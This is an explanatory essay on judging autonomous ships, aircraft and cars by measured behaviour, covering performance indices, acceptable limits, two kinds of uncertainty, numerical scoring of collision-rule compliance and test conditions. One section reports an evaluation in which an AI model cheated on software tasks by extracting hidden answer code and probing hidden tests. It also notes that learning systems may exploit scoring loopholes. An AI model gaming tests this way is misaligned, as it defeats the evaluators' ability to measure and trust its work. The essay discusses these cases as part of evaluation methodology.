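# Assessing the competency of autonomous systems from measured behaviour and its uncertainty

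## Judging an autonomous system by its behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts towards a goal without a person directing each action. Examples include unmanned ships and aircraft, self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. Before such a machine is put into service, a regulator, a buyer such as a navy, or an insurer has to judge whether it is good enough to certify, buy or insure at a given premium. On a crewed ship, engineers vouch for the hull and engines, and examiners have licensed the people on the bridge. On a ship without a crew, nobody has licensed the part that makes the decisions. Competency assessment aims to fill that gap by establishing whether the system can perform given tasks to a stated standard under stated conditions.

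Shipping has no settled way of judging an autonomous system by its behaviour. *The role of assurance in supporting a thriving maritime autonomy sector* (2026), a talk given in June at the Advanced Maritime Technology Conference, called for new measures of confidence in machines that take critical decisions. It described the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships as high-level enough to be open to interpretation. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the classification society Lloyd's Register are building a testbed for such ships. Attendees at one maritime workshop had moved from "not at all confident" to "somewhat confident" in the development of safety assurance, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Navigating Towards Autonomy* (2024).

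Tristan Perez, who led work on autonomy assurance at an Australian defence research centre, proposed an answer in the October 2019 edition of Australian Defence Magazine. Judge the system by its behaviours, he argued, and work out how uncertain you remain about them. A behaviour in this sense is a performance index, meaning a quantity that someone can measure during a mission, together with the range of values that counts as acceptable. Perez's example is an unmanned vessel that must keep clear of other traffic and obey the collision regulations; distance to the nearest ship would be one index. He laid out six steps:

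1. Define the operations and missions that the system is for.
2. Define the relevant behaviours for each of them.
3. Define the environment for the assessment, including the ways in which people or other machines can intervene.
4. Assess the system over selected conditions to quantify the uncertainty.
5. Present the results to the people who must decide.
6. Support them in deciding.

Most of the technical work is in the fourth step. Perez concedes that nobody can test every scenario and that some uncertainty will remain after any amount of testing. The assessor therefore treats statements about behaviour as hypotheses and uses the test data to compute how probable each one is. The last two steps are included because regulators, insurers, buyers and developers face different decisions, and badly presented information can hinder all of them. The article is a proposal and reports no trial, and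 its worked numbers come from earlier papers on aircraft.

Perez also wanted to establish integrity, not just competency. He borrowed from philosophy a model in which trust combines the two and integrity matters more, because people forgive a lapse of skill sooner than a lapse of honesty. Australian defence personnel told him much the same. They most wanted a system that can do what it reports it can do in the current conditions, and after that a chance to train with it before deployment. Perez would build in integrity at the design stage and address competency through learning, redesign and testing. However, a good part of integrity depends on the competency assessment, because checking whether a system's reports about its own abilities are true requires measuring those abilities.

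### Ships in waves and pilots on test

The first half of the procedure predates autonomous systems. Perez likens it to seakeeping analysis, which navies, including Australia's, use to assess how competing designs behave in waves before choosing one in a tender. In *Recent Advances in the Seakeeping Assessment of Ships*, McCreight and Stahl (1985) combined the way a ship moves, the seas at a particular location, and the motion that a particular mission can tolerate. They calculated the ship's motion using transfer functions, which convert waves into motions of the hull, and used wave data for the North Atlantic and North Pacific to find the percentage of time the ship could carry out its mission. In 1989 the David Taylor Research Center, a US Navy laboratory, compiled sets of motion limits for various naval missions, with their derivations.

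DST Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, has applied this kind of reasoning to the purchase of a hydrographic survey capability. Its analysts used an example mission to derive three key performance parameters: seakeeping during launch and recovery, seakeeping in transit, and resistance at transit speed. They then compared three types of vessel on these parameters.

All the parts of a behavioural assessment are already here: a measured quantity, an acceptable range, and an average over the weather. An autonomous system also makes decisions. Standard software can predict a hull's motions from its shape, but no comparable program predicts what a collision-avoidance system will do when two ferries and a yacht converge on its vessel, so the assessor has to run the system and observe it. Perez therefore added safety, decision making and dealings with people to the list of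 behaviours, and faults and other abnormal conditions to the environment.

The probabilities came from work on unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). In the early 2010s the International Civil Aviation Organization was focusing its guidance on remotely piloted aircraft, expecting a remote pilot to make the decisions in an emergency. There was no agreed way to certify aircraft that would handle emergencies themselves. Perez and various co-authors had published on this problem in 2009 and 2011. In 2012, *Evaluation of Robust Autonomy and Implications on UAS Certification and Design*, by Perez, Williams and de Lamberterie, restated their framework in standard measures of reliability. It defined "robust autonomy", the property to be measured, as the ability to continue operating despite faults or to shut down safely. A companion paper by the same three, *Computational Aspects of Probabilistic Assessment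 of UAS Robust Autonomy*, gave the arithmetic.

*A probabilistic framework for the assessment of robust autonomy* (De Lamberterie, 2013), a doctoral thesis, applied the method to a reconnaissance aircraft with actuator faults. *Risk-management of UAS Robust Autonomy for Integration into Civil Aviation Safety Frameworks* (Perez, Clothier and Williams, 2013) tightened the definition by requiring the system to continue or abort *without breaching a minimum level of acceptable safety*. Under the 2012 wording, an aircraft that kept flying after a fault and endangered everyone around it could arguably still have qualified. The paper also introduced a loss function, which assigns a number to how undesirable each outcome is, so that whoever manages the risk can consider consequences as well as probabilities.

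The 2012 argument rests on a comparison with pilot licensing, in which an examiner assesses a candidate's behaviour without studying the brain activity behind it. The examiner watches whether the candidate decides well as a situation deteriorates, follows the procedures taught in training, obeys the rules, and keeps the aircraft within its limits of altitude, airspeed and airspace. The candidate has to act in ways that make a good outcome as likely as possible over the range of emergencies in the test, though not every simulated emergency is expected to end well.

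Perez and colleagues proposed to test the manufacturer's control computer as an examiner tests a candidate pilot. They would connect it to a simulated aircraft and environment (hardware-in-the-loop simulation) and expose it to bad weather, failing sensors and other traffic. They would score it on measures grouped under the pilots' maxim "aviate, navigate, communicate". The system would only have to stay within limits fixed in advance, not find the best action, so many different designs might pass. The comparison with a pilot is imperfect, because an examiner can assume much about a human candidate that nobody can assume about a machine. But it led to the conclusion that, if no test can guarantee a good outcome in every emergency, the result has to be a probability.

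### Behaviour and competency defined

The formal definition is short. Let *r* be a performance index and *R* the set of its acceptable values. Success, *S*, is the event that *r* stays in *R* for the whole mission:

*S* ≡ {*r* ∈ *R*}

In the 2012 example of a 28-kilogram unmanned aircraft, one index was bank angle, and its acceptable range was up to 60 degrees to either side. A flight that banks to 61 degrees, even for a second, fails on that index. Each other index has its own acceptable range or set, so the same flight can succeed on bank angle and fail on position. Once the flight is over, *S* is either true or false, and anyone with the recording can check which.

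Before the flight, *S* is uncertain, and how uncertain depends on the conditions. The operating envelope is the weather, traffic, faults and human interventions under which the assessor means to judge the system. The conditional success probability is the probability that *r* stays in *R* under one condition in the envelope, such as a 20-knot wind with a fault in the right aileron. The mission success probability is the average of these probabilities over the envelope, with each condition weighted by how likely it is. The 2012 papers call these two quantities "coverage probability" and "measure of robust autonomy", respectively. Perez and colleagues left it to the airworthiness authorities to decide how high the mission success probability must be.

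*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines competency more broadly, as the set of skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of a system for it to carry out tasks to a desired standard. Skills are general capabilities not tied to one task, while behaviours are the system's observed performance on particular tasks and its approach to them. The paper's running example is a truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. An evaluator might care about what the truck achieves, such as the delivery time or the number of doughnuts damaged, and also about how it behaves on the way, such as its courtesy to other road users.

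Much of this translates directly. Outcomes correspond to performance indices, the evaluator's standards to acceptable ranges, and the context to the operating envelope. Even courtesy could become an index if people agreed on a measure for it, perhaps the gap the truck leaves when it merges. But the two groups draw the boundary of the system differently. Israelsen and colleagues assess the "agent", meaning the algorithms, models and data, and count the hardware as part of the context. Perez and colleagues include the reliability of the physical aircraft in robust autonomy. A worn servo therefore lowers the aircraft's own score for Perez and colleagues, whereas Israelsen and colleagues would treat it as a harder context for the same software.

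The main difference between judging a person and judging an autonomous system is in inferring skills. A test shows performance on the tasks in the test, and to infer a general skill from it the assessor needs a theory of how performance carries over from one task to another. People have a rough but serviceable theory of this kind about one another. Israelsen and colleagues open their paper with a warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that this theory does not apply to AI systems. Perez's approach largely avoids this problem, but a finding of competency holds only for the stated tasks and conditions, so an owner who wants to use the system for something else needs a new assessment.

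### Two kinds of uncertainty

A coin known to be fair lands heads with probability one half, and studying it further will not improve the prediction of the next toss. If a coin of unknown origin lands heads three times in five tosses, and every possible bias seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss is 4/7, or about 0.57. This is close to the figure for the fair coin, but much less is known about the second coin. Its long-run rate of heads has a 95% credible interval (the range that contains it with probability 0.95, given the tosses and the starting assumption) of roughly 0.22 to 0.88. With 300 heads in 500 tosses, the interval would shrink to about 0.56 to 0.64, but the next toss would be hardly any easier to predict.

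Judging an autonomous system involves two kinds of uncertainty. Missions vary, for example when a gust arrives at a bad moment or a servo fails on final approach instead of in the cruise. The assessor also doesn't know how often the system copes with such events. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Both also arise in ship operability, where *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainties in Ship Operability Study* (Petranović and Parunov, 2025) considers lack of knowledge as well as the randomness of the waves.

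The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More testing reduces ignorance about the success rate, but a system that fails one mission in ten needs to be improved or given an easier mission. A regulator who sees a wide interval should ask for more tests, and one who sees a narrow interval around a poor success rate can refuse approval without further testing. A single predicted probability combines ignorance about the success rate with the chance of failure, so the regulator needs the interval as well. Perez and colleagues separated the two in their calculations by treating the success rate as an unknown quantity with its own probability distribution. Test results narrow that distribution, and the assessor then averages over it to predict the outcome of the next mission.

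### Behaviour alone, or the design as well

Perez claims that judging a system only by its behaviour has several advantages, the first being that the requirements do not depend on the technology. A requirement to stay 500 metres from other ships applies equally to hand-written rules and to a neural network, and it still applies if one replaces the other. This claim holds up well, because success is defined only in terms of the recorded index. Perez adds in Australian Defence Magazine that regulations and parts of the law, such as negligence, are also often framed in terms of behaviour, so the same kind of test can serve for some legal and ethical requirements.

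The second advantage is commercial. Manufacturers guard their software, and a behavioural test may not require them to disclose it. Perez and colleagues pointed to a precedent in the offshore industry, where the Norwegian company Marine Cybernetics tested ships' positioning and power-management systems independently of the vendors, and classification societies received the resulting certificates. But the assessor still needs the control hardware, and therefore the manufacturer's cooperation. An assessor who knows nothing of the design also has less idea where to look for weaknesses. When the aircraft in the 2012 example strayed too far from its path, for instance, its developers had to examine how long the system took to detect a fault before they could suggest a repair.

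Perez's third claim is that machines are better suited to testing than people. An assessor can run a machine through far more scenarios, as often as necessary, and its effort does not slacken because the test is simulated. This is true of the machine, but it does not establish how closely the simulator resembles the sea.

The alternative is to examine the system's design and code. The strictest way to do this is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of the system has some property in every state it can reach. In slides from 2017, researchers at the University of Sheffield recommended formal verification wherever it is possible, because it gives absolute guarantees. For everything else they recommended stochastic verification, which gives probabilistic guarantees. Conventional control systems suit mathematical analysis because they have a limited number of architectures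 and engineers understand how they fail. The researchers listed the failure modes of autonomous systems, and even their performance requirements, as open questions.

A proof is absolute only within its model and assumptions. Israelsen and colleagues object that formal approaches to competency rely on strong assumptions about the task and the design, which no longer hold once conditions become uncertain. Behavioural testing similarly depends on which conditions the assessor thought to include. A regulator can weigh both kinds of evidence. A proof that a ship's steering logic never orders a turn towards a vessel it has detected is valuable, but someone still has to test how often it detects vessels in heavy rain.

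## Choosing behaviours and setting acceptable ranges

A behavioural test can only detect failures in what the assessor chose to measure. An unmanned ship could keep well clear of all other traffic, run aground, and still pass if nobody had chosen the depth of water under the keel as an index. The assessor therefore starts from the mission and asks what a crew would have to do on it. Perez wrote in Australian Defence Magazine that people on ships operate the vessel, navigate and communicate, and have to keep doing all three when something goes wrong.

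### From the mission to a list of indices

Perez and colleagues drew up such a list for unmanned aircraft in 2012. They divided the pilots' maxim "aviate, navigate, communicate" into six groups of measures, with the most important first:

1. staying inside the flight envelope, meaning the combinations of speed and load that the airframe can bear;
2. keeping clear of other aircraft;
3. being able to land, including in an emergency;
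4. reaching the required place at the required time;
5. respecting airspace boundaries;
6. keeping up the data link and contact with air traffic control.

Eleven example indices followed. Most are quantities that onboard instruments can record, such as climb rate, bank angle, airspeed and load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight). The kinetic energy in an emergency landing is presumably a proxy for the harm the aircraft could do on the ground. "Sense and avoid" and "ability to land" are abilities, so the assessor still has to choose a quantity to measure for each, perhaps the smallest distance to another aircraft for the first and the distance from the runway's centreline at touchdown for the second.

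The order of priority is a requirement too. An aircraft in trouble should give up less important requirements before more important ones, for example by leaving its planned track before it stalls. The assessor has to record when each breach happened, because separate verdicts on each index don't show the order. An aircraft that left its track to avoid a stall, but stalled anyway, gets the same two fails as one that drifted off its track because it had stalled.

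Perez and colleagues also allowed measures to depend on the phase of flight and on whether the situation is normal, abnormal or an emergency. It seems fair to set looser limits for an aircraft with a jammed aileron than for an undamaged one. However, if the aircraft's own software declares the emergency, software that declares emergencies too readily would be held to looser limits. The assessor is better placed to judge when the emergency began, having introduced the fault into the simulation.

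The worked example used only six of the listed indices. The 28-kilogram aircraft was meant for watching surf conditions a kilometre off the coast, and the test covered its approach to the point of recovery. The acceptable ranges were a bank angle within 60 degrees, a load factor within 3.5, an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) within 11.5 degrees, an airspeed below 30 metres per second, and a position within 5 metres of the planned path, both horizontally and vertically. Because none of the six indices concerns other traffic, the landing itself or communication, a perfect result would have shown only that the autopilot could handle the aircraft and follow a path.

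### Where the limits come from

The six limits are not all justified in the same way. Engineers can work out limits on load and angle of attack from the airframe, because a wing breaks past some load and stalls past some angle of attack. These limits are hard to dispute, but they mark where damage or loss of control begins, and an aircraft that spends a whole flight just inside them is not flying well. The 5-metre tolerance on position comes from the mission. An aircraft has to be in the right place when it approaches its recovery point, but it could drift further out over the surf without harm. The aircraft did worst on position, and Perez and colleagues noted that the tolerance was stringent. A looser tolerance would have improved the result without any change to the aircraft.

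Some limits depend on what people can do. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) discusses two crashes in which a Tesla on "autopilot" ran into the back of a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour. The car's radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects. To avoid needless braking, the designers had the autopilot ignore those radar returns and left the driver to watch for real obstacles. The number of obstacles such a system may acceptably miss therefore depends on how reliably a driver with little else to do keeps watching the road, and an assessor who set that limit from the radar's performance alone would be assuming that the driver never looks away.

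Many ships' captains will let another vessel pass closer than usual only if certain officers are on the bridge or the engines are ready for a quick manoeuvre. An unmanned ship has no officers on the bridge, so the assessor has to decide whether it ever qualifies for the smaller distance.

Often someone has to choose a number. Austel, Steidel and Westphal, in *Formal Specification of Traffic Scenarios in Scenario-based Testing of Maritime Assistance Systems*, describe doing this for a trial of a ship's object-detection system. The written instructions called for an object "a few meters" ahead or "slightly" to port of a ship moving at "slow" speed. After interviewing the test engineer, they set the distance between the centres of ship and object at 10 to 15 metres, the bearing at 0 to 10 degrees to port, and the speed at 1.5 to 2 knots. These numbers are for setting up a trial, but the same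 procedure works for the acceptable ranges used to judge one. The analyst writes a first version, asks the client for examples that should and should not count, checks the version against them, and revises it until they agree.

It is legitimate to use judgement in setting acceptable ranges, but the people who will rely on the result should set them before the test. A developer who has already seen the results can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding limit that the system meets.

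### Rules without numbers

Law seems the best source of limits because everyone at sea must obey the same rules, but some of those rules give no numbers. Under the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), when two ships risk colliding, one is usually the give-way vessel and must keep clear, while the other is the stand-on vessel and must keep its course and speed. In a head-on meeting, both turn to starboard. The rules also require a "safe speed", action in "ample time" and course changes that are "readily apparent", but they don't define any of these numerically.

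The vagueness is deliberate. Rule 6, on safe speed, lists a dozen factors for a ship with radar to consider, including visibility, traffic density, stopping distance, sea state and draught. No single speed would suit both a harbour launch on a clear morning and a loaded tanker in fog. Merchant ships, gas carriers and fishing trawlers also differ in how close they usually pass to other vessels.

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, looked for numerical thresholds in custom and admiralty court judgments. By custom, a turn is readily apparent if it is at least 30 degrees, while the minimum in case law is 35. Courts have held ships partly to blame for collisions because they turned too little. Woerner and colleagues also found that several designers of collision-avoidance software had claimed to comply with the COLREGs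 without saying which rules they meant or how they had measured compliance.

To fix this, they gave each encounter two scores between 0 and 100%, one for safety and one for following the rules. The safety score starts from the distance between the ships at their closest approach. The evaluator sets four distances: collision, near miss, minimum acceptable and preferred. The score rises from zero at the collision distance to 100% at the preferred distance. This is more informative than counting collisions, which treats a pass at 20 metres and a pass at 2 kilometres as equal successes.

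Distance is not enough, because crossing just ahead of another ship's bow is much more dangerous than crossing behind its stern at the same range. Woerner and colleagues therefore score the angles between the ships as well. If *α* is the angle between the other ship's heading and the line from it to one's own ship at closest approach, one part of the angle score is

(1 − cos *α*) / (1 − cos 80°)

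for angles up to 80 degrees, and 100% beyond. A ship with the other's bow pointing straight at it scores zero on this part, and one 40 degrees off the other's bow scores about 28%.

The evaluator then has to combine the distance and angle scores, and the result can depend on the formula chosen. Suppose a ship scores 90% for its passing distance but only 20% for its angles. An equally weighted average gives 55%, while multiplying the two scores gives 18%. A formula that raises the distance score by up to a fifth for good angles, and never lowers it for bad ones, gives about 94%. Woerner and colleagues offer all three methods and leave the choice to the evaluator.

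Woerner and colleagues start a vessel's score for following the rules at 100% and subtract points for each fault. A stand-on vessel that alters course loses nothing up to 2 degrees, then steadily more until it reaches the full penalty at 30 degrees. With the default penalty of 50 points, a turn of 16 degrees loses 25. A give-way vessel, however, should turn at least 30 degrees. The acceptable ranges for the same index are therefore nearly opposite for the two ships, and the assessor has to know a ship's role before judging it. The role is not always obvious. The COLREGs define a head-on meeting as one on reciprocal or "nearly reciprocal" courses, which Woerner and colleagues set by default to within 13 degrees, so both ships must turn at 12 degrees but one may have a duty to hold its course at 14.

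They did not set a pass mark, leaving it to whoever tunes the scoring, probably the designer during development and the authority during certification. Hagen's doctoral thesis, *Topics on Marine Collision Avoidance* (2022), refined the method and added new scoring schemes, but it did not set a pass mark either. A developer may not need one, since two grades are enough to compare two versions of the software. Heistand, in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, wanted to make that comparison between a vessel's latest software and the previous version, and borrowed the grading rubric that teachers use, with separate criteria and a weighted average. A regulator deciding whether to let a ship sail does need a pass mark, and should also be wary of averages, because good marks for early action can make up for passing dangerously close.

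### Writing the rules in signal temporal logic

In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) at DNV, a classification society based in Norway, put a pass mark into the rules. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "the distance to the other ship is more than 500 metres", which can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". "Always" means that a statement must hold at every moment of a given period, and "eventually" means that it must hold at one moment at least. A safety requirement might be "always more than 500 metres away", and a requirement to resume the voyage after avoiding another ship might be "eventually back within 50 metres of the planned track".

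A computer can check such a statement against a recorded run and return true or false. It can also calculate a robustness score, which tells by how much the run met or missed the requirement. For "always" the score is the worst margin at any moment. If *d* is the distance to the other ship, the score for staying more than 500 metres away is

minimum over the run of (*d* − 500).

If the minimum allowed distance is 500 metres, three runs with closest approaches of 620, 510 and 470 metres score +120, +10 and −40. The first two runs pass and the third fails, but a count of passes would not show that the second came within 10 metres of failing. The score for "eventually" is the best margin at any moment. If a ship must at some point return to within 50 metres of its track, and the closest it gets is 30 metres, it scores +20. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not"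 reverses the sign.

Joining two requirements with "and" means taking the lower of their margins, which can be in different units, so someone must first decide how many degrees of turn are worth as much as 100 metres of distance. Pedersen and colleagues scale every margin and cap it so that all scores fall between −1 and 1. In the illustration, dividing by 100 metres and capping would give 1, 0.1 and −0.4, and a fourth run with a closest approach of 2 kilometres would also score 1. Scaling does not change a score's sign, so it does not affect whether a run meets any one requirement. But it can change which requirement looks closest to failing, and testers may later use the scores to choose what to test next.

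A score for "always" also depends only on the worst moment, so it is −40 whether the system spends ten seconds or ten minutes at 470 metres.

The two groups turned the same phrases into quite different measurements:

| Wording in the COLREGs | Woerner and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "in ample time" | How much of the range at first detection the ship used up before it acted | Enlarged zones around the two ships never touch |
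| "readily apparent" | A turn of at least 30 degrees or a halving of speed, by default | The first change of course or speed reaches a set minimum |
| "safe distance" | Score rising through four set distances | Smaller zones around the two ships never touch |
| "safe speed" | No score; factors listed for later work | Between a minimum manoeuvring speed and a ceiling that falls with poor visibility, heavy traffic or a nearby shore |
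| Stand-on vessel keeps course and speed | Penalty grows between 2 and 30 degrees of turn | Only small changes until the other ship comes within a set time of collision |

The phrase "ample time" can be interpreted in different ways. Under the method of Woerner and colleagues, a ship that detects another at 10 kilometres and turns at 4 has used up 60% of the available distance and loses marks for the delay. Pedersen and colleagues don't measure delay, but draw a zone around each ship, longer at higher speed, and require that the two stay apart. A ship that turned late but sharply enough to escape could meet that requirement and still lose marks under Woerner's method.

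The rules first oblige the stand-on vessel to hold its course, then permit it to act if the other ship does nothing, and finally oblige it to act. Pedersen and colleagues assign times to these stages. In their example, the stand-on vessel must hold its course until the other ship is seven minutes from a collision, may manoeuvre after that, and must manoeuvre from five minutes. The other ship should never get within two minutes of a collision. They stress that these numbers are only examples and could change with the ship and the place. They plan to look for better ones in recorded ship tracks, accident reports and interviews with experienced navigators.

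### When the rules conflict

A ship that meets two others at once can have conflicting duties. Pedersen and colleagues simulated a 150-metre ship heading east that meets one ship head-on while another crosses from the north-west. It must turn to starboard for the first and hold its course and speed for the second. Neither of the other ships takes avoiding action.

They scored two ways of handling the encounter. If the ship turns to starboard, it passes the oncoming ship well but comes too close to the crossing one. Against the crossing ship, it scores −0.02 on the duty to avoid immediate danger, −0.13 on the rule about avoiding action, and −1 on the duties of a stand-on vessel. If the ship makes a full circle before turning to starboard, every score is above zero, though the lowest is only 0.01.

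The circle also earns a perfect 1 for the stand-on vessel's duties, which is odd because a ship that turns through 360 degrees is not keeping its course in the ordinary sense. The formula may use only the net change of course, which is zero after a full circle. An officer on the crossing ship would expect the stand-on vessel to hold steady and would probably give the circle a lower score. Woerner and colleagues report that courts read the duty to keep course and speed as a duty to be steady and predictable, and that courts also allow a stand-on vessel to manoeuvre for another ship to which it owes a duty. On that reading, the plain turn to starboard would be excusable in itself and the ship's only fault would be passing too close, so a scheme based on the case law might compare the two runs quite differently.

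Ranking the rules is another way to settle conflicts. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Krasowski and Althoff ranked emergency manoeuvres first, crossing, head-on and overtaking duties joint second, and standing on last. Under this ranking, a stand-on vessel can have to give way when the other ship changes course. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach Rule 13, which requires an overtaking ship to keep clear of the other until it is well past, even if the angle between them changes. A simple ranking can therefore be sensible in general but wrong in particular cases.

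### Competencies for road vehicles

Regulators of road vehicles began by listing abilities. In 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published 28 behavioural competencies for automated cars, adapted from research in California. They include merging at low speed, responding to stopped vehicles, and making appropriate right-of-way decisions. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has since published recommended practices for evaluating such competencies and measuring safety with metrics such as crashes and breaches of traffic law.

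Lists like NHTSA's help an assessor avoid omissions, but "appropriate right-of-way decisions" is no more measurable than "ample time". To turn a low-speed merge into a behaviour in Perez's sense, someone has to choose an index, such as how hard the car behind has to brake, and decide how much braking is acceptable. Crash counts are easy to define, but they become available late, and an assessor cannot tell from them which competency was lacking.

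Road vehicles also show that assessors cannot always set limits separately. A self-driving car that brakes for every plastic bag is uncomfortable and may cause a collision behind it, while one that ignores doubtful objects may hit a person. With the same sensors, reducing false alarms increases missed hazards. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish this kind of shortfall from a fault that better engineering can remove, and from one that no available design can avoid. An assessor who sets strict limits on both errors without knowing which kind of shortfall is involved may find that no car can pass. That may still be the right result, for instance if the two limits together are the least the public should accept.

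### Good outcomes from bad decisions

A ship that turns to port in a head-on meeting may still keep an acceptable distance because the other ship happens to stop. It then passes on distance despite its bad decision. A good decision can also end badly, so a pilot's examiner does not judge by the outcome alone. Woerner and colleagues likewise score obedience to the rules separately from safety.

Sparrow and colleagues think that an assessor needs to examine how a machine makes decisions as well as how it acts. They divide decision making into perceiving what is there, reasoning about what it means, and selecting what to do, and argue that mission results and "black box" testing cannot establish that all three are dependable. There are too many possible situations to test them all, and a statistical sample is not enough either, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise.

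Sparrow and colleagues use the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her but not tried to avoid her. Writing before the official investigation was complete, they set out several possible explanations. The car might have mistaken her for a harmless object or misjudged where she was, which would be errors of perception. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time, which would be an error of reasoning. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly and left the response to the human driver, as its designers intended. These possibilities look the same from the outside, but each needs a different repair.

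This is a strong argument for looking inside a system to repair it, but a weaker one for looking inside to judge it. A regulator can refuse to approve a car that fails to avoid pedestrians without knowing why it fails. The argument is stronger when judging a car that passes. A car that stops for pedestrians because it recognises crossings, not people, will do well in every test that includes a crossing. More varied tests would expose this if testers thought to remove the crossing, but examining what the car had recognised would expose it sooner.

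An assessor can partly check a system's internal picture of the world by treating its intermediate reports as behaviour. If a ship must list the vessels it has detected and their positions, the assessor can compare that list with the truth and set an acceptable error. But the manufacturer then has to provide the list in a form that people can read, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that a machine's internal picture may be nothing like a human one. Correcting every difference would also be a mistake, because some information that people find useful may not affect the machine's choices.

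### Conduct that leaves no trace

Some duties, such as the lookout by sight and hearing that the COLREGs require, hardly show in a recorded track. Woerner and colleagues suggest checking that a ship's microphones and cameras work whenever it is under way. This is easy to do, but a ship can fail to notice a kayak even when all its sensors are working. Woerner and colleagues also propose an immediate fail on Rule 7, which concerns the risk of collision, for any system that does not explicitly consider whether another ship is getting closer on a constant bearing, the classic sign of a coming collision. This consideration happens inside the system, so to test it by behaviour, the assessor would have to construct encounters in which a ship that ignored the bearing would visibly do the wrong thing.

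Unwritten custom is even harder to assess. By what sailors call the law of gross tonnage, small craft stay out of the way of very large ships even when the rules give the small craft priority. An autonomous launch that holds its course in front of a container ship because it has priority would score well against the written rules, but mariners would judge it badly. An assessor could add an index for this custom, but would first have to find out from mariners how small a vessel must be for it to apply, and how far it extends.

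The ethical requirements that Perez hoped to test by behaviour raise the same difficulty. Assessors can measure whether a vessel stops for a person in the water, but agreeing on an index for treating people with respect is much harder. It is better to leave such a requirement off the list, and report the omission, than to measure something easier and present it as a measure of that requirement.

### Meeting the index without the intended conduct

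A ship can keep 500 metres from all traffic by staying in harbour, but a second index that measures progress along the route closes this loophole. A less obvious loophole is to make a series of small turns where a rule calls for a large one, so Pedersen and colleagues count only the first change when a manoeuvre consists of several. Designers rarely exploit such loopholes deliberately, but software that learns by trial and error to raise its score may find them.

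In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR reports results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

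The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

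How to count cheating depends on what the assessor wants to know. An assessor who wants to know whether the model will do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure, since following the rules is part of the standard. That figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate its ability, because it credits the model with solving problems whose answers it had looked up. An assessor who records only a pass or a fail for each run can't later separate the runs that involved cheating from the rest. METR had marked those runs separately, so it could calculate all three figures. Even so, it had to rely on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

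## Defining the conditions for the assessment

A ship that keeps 500 metres clear of other vessels on a quiet afternoon may fail to do so at night, in a crowded strait, with a faulty radar. The assessor therefore has to decide which conditions to test and estimate how likely each one is. The chosen conditions limit which failures the tests can reveal, and their probabilities determine how much each failure counts in the final figure.

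### The operational and interventional environments

Perez, in Australian Defence Magazine, divides a system's environment into operational and interventional. The operational environment is whatever the system encounters while it works. For a ship, he includes weather, sea state, depth, visibility, obstacles, the health of sensors and actuators, and cyberattacks. The interventional environment is what people and other autonomous systems can do to change the system's behaviour. It ranges from no possible intervention after launch, to a person stepping in only when something goes wrong, to a person operating the system remotely throughout.

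Sensor health is listed as part of the environment, although the sensors are on board, because a sensor failure is external to the decision-making software, as a squall is, and a tester can impose either. Conditions on board and outside the ship can also overlap. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals, so the ship's surroundings appear normal while the attacker is in effect steering. A test in which GPS fails does not cover spoofing, because software that copes with having no position may still follow a false one.

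Road-vehicle engineers use a related concept, the operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines it as the part of a vehicle's surroundings in which it was designed to operate safely. The manufacturer chooses this domain, but a change in the weather can take the system outside it. For example, a ferry designed for two-metre waves can meet three-metre waves halfway across. The assessor should therefore also test conditions just outside the design domain and include an index that measures how the system behaves there.

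Stopping is not always a good response. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours until employees moved them, according to the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023). *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes Rødseth and colleagues' version of the design domain for ships, which adds the human operators' abilities and the fallbacks available when the automation reaches its limits.

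### Human intervention as a test condition

The operating envelope of most ships will include people for some time. The International Maritime Organization adopted its code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, for voluntary use from 1 July. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reported that the master keeps overall responsibility under the code, even when not on board.

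An operator ashore can intervene at several levels. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes strategic control, such as a fuel-saving instruction to a whole fleet, from tactical control, which influences one ship's decisions, and direct control, in which the operator works the ship's functions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes what can happen when a hazard appears:

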